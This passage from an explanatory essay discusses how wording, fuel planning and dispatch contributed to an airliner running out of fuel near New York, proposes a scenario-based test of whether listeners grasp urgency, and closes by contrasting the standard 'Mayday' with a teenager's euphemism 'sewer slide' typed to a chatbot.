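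Poor communication was also just part of what went wrong. The NTSB's report discusses how the crew and the airline's dispatchers planned the flight and its fuel, how well dispatchers followed the plane's progress, and how air traffic control managed the flow of planes into New York. Better fuel planning might have saved the passengers even if everyone had used the same words. The crew could also have declared an emergency before attempting the first landing, when the plane still had fuel.

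An idiom or proverb test wouldn't have caught this failure, because "priority" is a common English word that the controllers certainly knew. A better test would tell a listener the plane's remaining fuel, the waiting time and the distance to the nearest airport, then check whether the listener clears a runway when the pilot asks for "priority". Repeating the test with "emergency" would show how much the wording mattered.

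Pilots in grave danger are supposed to say "Mayday", which has one meaning that every controller learns, so controllers don't have to make such inferences. This works because pilots are trained to use the word. But a teenager who writes "sewer slide" (a sound-alike for "suicide") to a chatbot may be choosing those words because they don't set off an alarm.
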